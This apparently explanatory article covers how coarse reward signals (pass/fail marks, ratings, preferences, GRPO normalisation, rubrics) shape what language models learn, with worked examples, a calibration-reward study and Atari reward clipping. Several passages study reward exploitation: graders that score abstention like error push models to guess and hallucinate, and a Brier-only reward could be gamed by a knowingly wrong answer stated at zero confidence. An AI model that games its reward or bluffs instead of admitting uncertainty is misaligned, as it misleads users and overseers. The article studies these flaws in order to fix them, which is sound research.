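# How the resolution of a reward signal changes what a policy learns to optimize

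## What is the resolution of a reward signal, and where is it lost?

A reward signal is the number or label that rates the quality of a language model's answer during training. It can be a pass or fail mark from a program, a rating from one to five, a person's choice between two answers, a ranking of several answers or a decimal score from another model. The signal's resolution is how finely it separates answers of different quality. If two answers get the same mark, the training algorithm treats them as equally good, even if a careful reader would prefer one.

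Developers use reward signals late in training a language model. In pretraining, the model first learns to continue text, mostly from the web, which makes it fluent but not very good at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic remedy. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, collect human preferences between its answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Many developers now also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which a program scores.

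### From a judgment to an update

The policy is the model being trained. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training changes $\theta$ to make some answers more likely and others less likely. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

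A reward model $r(x,y)$ turns a prompt and an answer into one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. People rarely supply such numbers directly. They mostly choose the better of two answers, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics, connects the choice to the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

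The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The difference in the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over their data, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

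With a reward model in hand, the usual objective for the policy is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is necessary because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

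Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution of the objective above and turned it round, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over the preference pairs:

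$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$. Lowering the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but the formula doesn't include how much better the chosen answer was. When training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss gives every pair the same weight, however strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer.

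Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with scores rather than pairs. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO is popular for reasoning tasks, where the reward is often as coarse as possible, with only two values. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for competition mathematics, has the policy write 16 answers per problem and gives each one +1 if its final result is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise.

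### Levels and distances

A reward signal can be coarse because it has few levels, or because it records the order of answers without the distance between them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines ratings and comparisons. A rating assigns an item a value from a fixed set, such as {−1, 1} or the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A comparison labels one item as better than, worse than or equal to another. Moving from ratings to comparisons therefore removes the values altogether, rather than just changing the number of levels.

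Ordinal feedback contains only the order of the answers, while cardinal feedback also contains the size of the differences between them. Standard preference collection is ordinal because it identifies which answer people like more but not, as *ResponseRank* (2025) puts it, the distance between utilities. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) concludes that preferences arguably contain less information than scalar rewards, since anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences. This holds for exact rewards but not for the coarse ratings that people give in practice, where two answers can both deserve a 4 out of 5 even though a rater who sees them side by side can easily choose one.

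Suppose a policy answers the question "Why is the sky blue?" four times. Answer A attributes the color to reflections from the sea, B vaguely mentions sunlight, C correctly names scattering by air molecules, and D gives C's explanation and adds that short wavelengths scatter more than long ones. Let their true quality be 0, 1, 2 and 3. If raters make no mistakes, the common formats would record these answers as follows.

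| Format | Record for the four answers | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (pass from 2 up) | A 0, B 0, C 1, D 1 | Any difference between A and B, or between C and D |
| Five-point rating | A 1, B 2, C 4, D 5 | The equal spacing: the step from B to C looks twice as large as the others |
| All pairwise preferences | B≻A, C≻A, D≻A, C≻B, D≻B, D≻C | The size of every gap, and whether any answer is good |
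| Ranking | D, C, B, A | The same as for the pairwise preferences |
| Continuous score | A 0.0, B 1.0, C 2.0, D 3.0 | Nothing, as long as the score is accurate |

Stretching scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 over a scale from 1 to 5 gives 1, 2.33, 3.67 and 5, which round to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The five-point scale keeps all four answers distinct, but rounding makes the gap between the middle two twice as large as the others, even though the original scores are evenly spaced. An algorithm that treats the ratings as exact will learn from this distortion as readily as from the true differences.

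If D were ten times as good, with a quality of 30, the continuous score would change, but the pass mark, the six preferences and the ranking would stay the same. The rating would also stay the same if the rater had already given D the top mark.

If every answer were instead three points lower, so that even the best was as bad as A had been, every answer would fail, but the preferences and the ranking would not change. This is why Lambert warns that the chosen answer in preference data is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative. Losing the absolute level does not matter for a single prompt, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The sizes of the gaps between answers still affect the optimal policy, because the KL-penalised objective weighs them against the penalty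 for moving away from the reference policy.

Choices can reveal the size of the gap between two answers if many raters compare the same pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of raters who prefer one answer into a gap. If 73% preferred B over A, that would imply a gap of 1, and if 95% preferred D over A, a gap of 3. This works only because raters disagree. Without many judgments per pair, a reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising from other comparisons.

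### Counting in bits

A feedback format with $N$ possible outcomes carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits per record, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit, or 1.6 bits if the rater may declare a tie. A five-point rating carries up to 2.3 bits. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders and carries up to 4.6 bits, while a ranking of nine has 362,880 possible orders and carries up to 18.5 bits.

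In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Such a ranking can carry more information in total than a single rating, but it covers several answers instead of one. Per answer, a ranking of four carries at most 1.1 bits and a ranking of nine at most 2.1, while a five-point rating carries up to 2.3. A ranking has to cover at least twelve answers to exceed the rating's maximum per answer.

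Pairs drawn from one ranking also overlap. Once the record contains D≻C and C≻B, the pair D≻B adds no information. Nine answers make 36 pairs, which could carry 36 bits if they were unrelated, but the ranking holds at most 18.5. OpenAI ran into this problem in practice when the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

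Real signals fall short of their ceilings, mainly because the outcomes are not equally common. The average information in a record is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that receive mark $k$. For a pass or fail mark this reaches 1 bit when half the answers pass. It drops to 0.47 when 90% pass and to 0.08 when 99% do. Longer scales have the same weakness. If a judge gives 80% of answers a 4, 10% a 3 and 10% a 5, the five-point rating carries 0.92 bits, less than a well-balanced pass mark. Adding more levels at the bottom of that scale would change nothing, since the judge never uses the ones already there.

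Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* uses the same arithmetic to explain why self-play worked so well in earlier reinforcement learning. An opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the win rate close to 50%, where each game is most informative. Even at that rate, an attempt can provide very little information relative to the work it takes. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens, or word fragments, on a task near the limit of its ability. A pass-or-fail grade at the end of such an attempt provides less than one bit per million tokens.

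Errors reduce the useful information further, because wrong labels count toward entropy too. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each was right about 84% of the time, and when either answer is equally likely to be better, one labeler's comparison carries only about 0.36 bits about which one truly is. This assumption is rough, since two people can share a bias and some disagreements are matters of taste, but the nominal 1 bit is clearly too high.

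### Where the detail disappears

A reward signal can lose resolution when a person or automated grader judges an output, when developers convert the judgments into training data, and when the optimizer normalises the rewards. A distinction affects the policy only if it survives all three steps.

When resolution is lost at the judgment, the cause is often a criterion that nobody wrote down. *PAPO* (2026) gives the example of mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward, where a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess receive the same advantage. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, have more levels but can fail in the same way. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as the weighted sum of yes-or-no grades divided by the highest possible total. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the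 rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. The rubric needs another criterion to separate them, because both would still get full marks if the limewater criterion were worth ninety points. The researchers also prove that the error in the training gradient is at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy, so a long rubric can still allow a large error if it omits a heavily weighted criterion.

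Conversion can discard detail that raters supplied. Early work at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then kept only the direction, which cuts the maximum information per comparison from 3 bits to 1. Lambert calls this the most common practice. For UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, developers paired the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes stricter selection for DPO. Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality, and the developers of Qwen2 kept only the answers that a reward model liked most and least. Applied to the four answers about the sky, the Qwen2 rule keeps only the pair D≻A and drops B and C from training.

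Developers could preserve more of the reward signal's resolution when training the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the reward model's loss, so that the scores for a pair rated 5 and 2 had to be further apart than those for a pair rated 5 and 4. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. This is one company's experience, but it is a reason to doubt that preserving more resolution at this stage always produces a better model.

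The last stage is the optimizer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which keeps their relative spacing but erases the unit. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 (using the sample standard deviation). Rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same advantages, as do 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. As *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) observes, even very small differences grow to order one, including those that are only noise. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

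*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, normalisation preserves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so a cardinal score becomes an ordinal one. Replacing a five-point judge with a hundred-point judge in this setup would only reduce the number of ties. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two answers and two pass-or-fail criteria, where total rewards run from 0 to 2. The reward pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), even though in the (0, 2) pair one answer met both criteria and the other met neither.

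Dropping the division does separate (0, 1) from (0, 2), but Liu and colleagues found that it did not improve training in a tool-calling task. One reason may be that some detail is lost before the division, when the scores are added. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on another, the sums are (1, 1, 1) and the group looks uniform. Their method normalises each criterion separately and then adds the results, which gives (0, 2) twice the advantage of (0, 1). It raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another. Resolution may not explain the whole gain, because separate normalisation also changes how much each criterion counts. For example, a reward that runs from −3 to 3 no longer outweighs one that runs from 0 to 1.

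## What does a policy do with differences that the reward does not record?

When two answers get the same reward, the policy still has to assign each a probability. In the KL-penalised objective, the reference policy determines their relative probabilities, which follows from the objective's exact solution.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

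$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve it in an appendix. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the denominator need not add up to 1, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into one:

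$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) connects this solution to Bayes' rule, with the reference policy acting as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. When two outputs tie in reward, the evidence fits both equally well, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy.

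The ratio between two answers makes this explicit, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every value of $\beta$. If the reference policy rarely gives a good answer, weakening the penalty therefore does not make that answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded one.

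If two answers have different rewards, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends exponentially on the gap. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Changing the size of reward gaps therefore changes the optimal policy even if the order of the answers, which is all that a pairwise preference records, stays the same.

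### The four answers again

Suppose the reference policy answers "Why is the sky blue?" with A (the sea) 40% of the time, B (vague) 30%, C (correct) 20% and D (correct and fuller) 10%, and let $\beta = 1$. If the rewards equal the true qualities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1. The products are 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01, which sum to 4.70, so D's share is 2.01/4.70, or 43%. The table gives the optimal policy for this reward and several coarser ones, with shares rounded to the nearest percent.

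| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| True quality: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9% | 17% | 31% | 43% |
| Five-point rating: 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4% | 8% | 38% | 51% |
| Pass from quality 2 up, worth 3 | 6% | 4% | 60% | 30% |
| Pass from quality 2 up, worth 1 | 26% | 20% | 36% | 18% |
| Pass from quality 2 up, worth 10 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Pass from quality 1 up, worth 3 | 3% | 48% | 32% | 16% |
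| Pass only at quality 3, worth 3 | 14% | 10% | 7% | 69% |

With a pass mark at quality 2 and a pass worth 3 points, the policy gives C 60% of the time and D 30%, the same two-to-one ratio as before training. Among the failures, A remains more common than B, although B is better. Raising the points for a pass moves probability from the failures to the passes, but D's probability can never exceed a third.

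The threshold determines which differences the reward records. With a lenient pass mark, the vague answer B becomes the most common because it was already the most common of the three that pass. A strict pass mark gives D a 69% share, more than it gets when the reward uses the true qualities, because the full 3 points now reward the last step from C to D. C's share drops to half that of A, the plainly wrong answer. If the policy cannot produce D, it will be wrong more often than a policy trained on the full scale.

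A pass-or-fail reward can look better than it is when the policies being compared have moved different distances from the reference policy. If answers of quality 2 or above pass and a pass is worth 3 points, average quality is 2.14, slightly above the 2.08 from training on the true qualities. But the pass-or-fail policy has also moved further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.78 instead of 0.54. Lowering the value of a pass to about 2.24 makes the distances equal, and average quality then falls to 1.95. No other reward can give higher average quality than the true qualities at the same distance, because training on the true qualities maximises average quality minus the KL penalty, and policies at the same distance have the same penalty.

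The rounding error in the five-point rating also affects the policy, which produces C 4.9 times as often as B instead of 1.8 times as often.

To overcome C's two-to-one lead, D needs a reward more than $\beta \log 2$ higher than C's, or about 0.69 here. A transformation that keeps the order can shrink the gap below that. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies the log-sigmoid function, $\log \sigma(r)$, to a reward model's scores, which turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into about −0.69, −0.31, −0.13 and −0.05. The gap between C and D shrinks from 1 to 0.08, and D's share at $\beta = 1$ is only 14%. The researchers needed a weaker KL penalty with transformed rewards to move the policy as far as with raw ones, because a policy gains little from moving further once the reward has flattened out. This flattening can be useful if high scores are unreliable, and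 some developers round a reward model's scores into a few levels for similar reasons.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to undo the reference policy's influence. Their method picks the most probable answer above a quality threshold as an anchor, then gives every other good answer a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times less probable it is than the anchor. With C as the anchor, D gets an extra 0.69 points, and if a pass is worth 3, C and D each end up with 46% of the probability. The method improved both quality and diversity in their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules. However, it does not recover the lost distinction, because D gets its bonus for being rare, and a correct but clumsy answer that was equally rare would get the same bonus.

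### Ties in actual training

GRPO replaces the raw reward with an advantage, so the developer no longer sets the value of a pass directly. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version with rewards of 0 and 1, a KL penalty and no limit on the size of each update. The optimal policy at each step again has the exponential form, so tied answers keep their reference ratio. The gap between a pass and a fail is approximately

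$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the previous policy's answers that passed. If 30% pass, the gap is 2.2, and if 99% pass, it is 10. GRPO therefore pushes harder against the remaining failures as a prompt becomes easy, but the extra force still cannot separate C from D.

Real training often disturbs the ratios between tied answers. In the ideal case described by Dymetman (2026) in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a pass-or-fail reward leads to the "filtered model" as $\beta$ approaches zero. This model is the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the rest scaled up. For the four answers, it gives C two thirds of the time and D one third. If developers drop the penalty entirely, as some now recommend for long reasoning, every mixture of passing answers earns the same reward, so a policy that always gives C scores as well as one that always gives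 D or alternates between them.

A policy with limited flexibility may be unable to match the filtered model, and the objective can then favor a poor substitute. In an example from Dymetman, three of five possible outputs pass, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy stays close to those probabilities but passes only 93% of the time. Another passes 98% of the time by putting 88% of its probability on a single output. The first has the lower KL penalty, but for any $\beta$ below about 0.064, the second scores higher because its five-percentage-point advantage in pass rate outweighs its larger penalty.

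*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the expected reward itself, which the KL term only counteracts. Training reinforces the answers that the policy samples. If C appears more often than D, it gets more reinforcement and appears more often still. The proposed remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes gain no advantage from being common.

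These explanations differ from that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who argue that the optimum itself is often narrow. Their argument explains why rare correct answers stay rare, but not why trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts, a finding Dymetman cites from several studies. At the exact optimum, every passing answer is at least as likely as it was in the reference policy, so the base model should never solve more problems, however many attempts both get. When it does, training has either missed the optimum or run without the penalty that defines it. The reference policy therefore gives a good first guess about the relative probabilities of tied answers after training, but a policy can also lose some of those answers through chance and limited flexibility.

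### Why guessing pays

The tie between C and D lowers quality somewhat, but a tie between admitting ignorance and making a false statement can teach the policy to make things up.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this to how benchmarks grade answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is 1/365.

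This argument is about evaluations, which influence how developers build and select models, but the same arithmetic applies when the grade is the training reward. If the policy's guesses are right one time in five on a group of questions it cannot tell apart, guessing scores 0.2 on average. If the reference policy guesses half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy is $e^{2}$, or 7.4, times as likely to guess as to abstain, so it guesses 88% of the time. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, a guess would average −0.6, and the optimal policy would guess about 0.2% of the time.

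Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty from a confidence threshold $t$. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and the expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They also want the instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can guess on an exam and hold back when errors carry a large penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

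*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in *Nature*, shows how much accuracy can miss by scoring errors and abstentions the same. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The researchers then gave four leading models from late 2025 a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. The researchers also tried prompts that stated a scoring rule with credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining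 earned $t$ points and an error earned 0. The safeguard then improved every model's score at every value of $t$ they tried. (When $t$ was 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models scored worse at $t$ = 0.75 and $t$ = 0.9 than if they had always abstained.

A test-taker who wants the highest expected score should behave the same way whether the rule gives $t$ points for abstaining or deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A policy in training may behave differently under the two rules because their scales differ. At a threshold of 75%, scores range from −3 to 1 under the penalty rule and from 0 to 1 under the credit rule, so with the same $\beta$, reward differences count four times as much under the penalty rule. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation.

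Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement training could reduce a model's rate of refusing such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, appropriate refusals largely returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This change added prompts on which refusing and guessing receive different rewards, while the number of reward levels stayed the same.

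The grouping of answers can matter more than the number of reward levels. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a two-valued reward that penalises an answer if it contains any incorrect content, so "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer rather than a wrong one. In theory, training should then make both correct answers and abstentions more likely relative to false answers, while keeping the reference policy's ratio of correct answers to abstentions. After this training, the hallucination rate on long answers was 37.5%. A continuous factuality score reduced hallucinations less and was sensitive to writing style and to errors in checking. An LLM judge's general quality score, which is also finer but does not specifically measure factuality, raised the rate to 65.4%.

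### Rewards for honest confidence

A penalty for wrong answers separates guessing from abstaining, but it treats all guesses alike, whether the model has a 10% or an 80% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

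$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced in 1950 to grade probability forecasts. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

Honest confidence maximises this reward. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier term is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

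Only the first term on the right-hand side depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p$. The expected reward for honestly reporting $q = p$ is therefore $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for reporting 60% confidence and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

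The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score also makes honest confidence optimal, but its penalties have no upper limit. Combined with the correctness term, it gives an honest model a higher expected reward for an answer that is certainly wrong (0) than for one with a 50% chance of being right (about −0.19). Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honest confidence is optimal, works if its penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

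They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In the table of results, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

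| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, whereas the calibration reward halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a separate run on mathematics, the calibration reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26, with almost the same accuracy.

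The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but that analysis is unlikely to have produced the gain by itself. In an ablation, asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

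A model that is right 70% of the time can have low calibration error by stating 70% confidence in every answer, but that confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this separation with a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On mathematics, the model trained with the calibration reward scored 0.67, against 0.78 for the separate classifiers. The reward made stated confidence better calibrated on average, but in that run it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the classifiers did.

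The reward also does not teach the model to abstain. Declining to answer and reporting zero confidence earns 0, while an honest guess earns $p^2$, so guessing still earns more. But the user now sees how much to trust the guess.

Even with a continuous reward, a policy can learn only from differences that appear in its own samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from confidence values that the policy states during training. If a model states 95% every time, its training never includes a comparison with 40% on the same question, even if the reward formula would score the two differently.

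### Reward clipping in Atari games

A similar problem arose in reinforcement learning before language models. DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games with one set of training settings, although the games award points on very different scales. To keep the updates at a manageable size, its developers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns a small fraction of that, but after clipping both were worth 1. The agent had no reference policy to break the tie, so it learned to collect the easier and more frequent pellets instead of maximising the total score.

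van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, removed the clipping. Their method, Pop-Art, subtracts a running mean from the values the network has to predict and divides by a running standard deviation. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when these statistics change. This keeps the size of the updates under control without making a ghost equal to a pellet. Before, the Ms. Pac-Man agent had cared no more about ghosts than about pellets. With Pop-Art it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

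Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. Across all 57, its mean improvement was 34%, but the median was only 0.4%. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level, which brought many points at once, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short planning horizon of about a dozen seconds, which led the Pop-Art agent to overvalue a large immediate reward.

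*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later Atari agents, including Agent57, mostly used a compression function that shrinks large values without making them equal. Clipping still produced a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives in the experiments of *Return-based Scaling* (2021), probably because a player can do well in many Atari games by collecting lots of prizes regardless of their size.

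## How many levels of quality can human raters distinguish?

The Atari games supplied exact points, which the developers then made coarser. When people supply the reward, the raters themselves limit its resolution, and a longer scale helps only if they can use the extra levels consistently. For about a century, psychologists and market researchers have studied how many levels people can use, mostly with questionnaires in which people rate services, feelings or their own personality.

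### Experiments on scale length

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 points, and on the last one people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again.

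In the table, reliability is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. Validity is the correlation between a person's five ratings combined and a separate overall score they gave the business. Discrimination is a t statistic that is larger when the ratings separate satisfied from dissatisfied customers more clearly. The last column shows how well respondents rated each scale, from 0 to 100, for letting them express their feelings.

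| Points on the scale | Reliability | Validity | Discrimination | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 19.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 16.8 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 18.6 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.7 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.4 | 79 |

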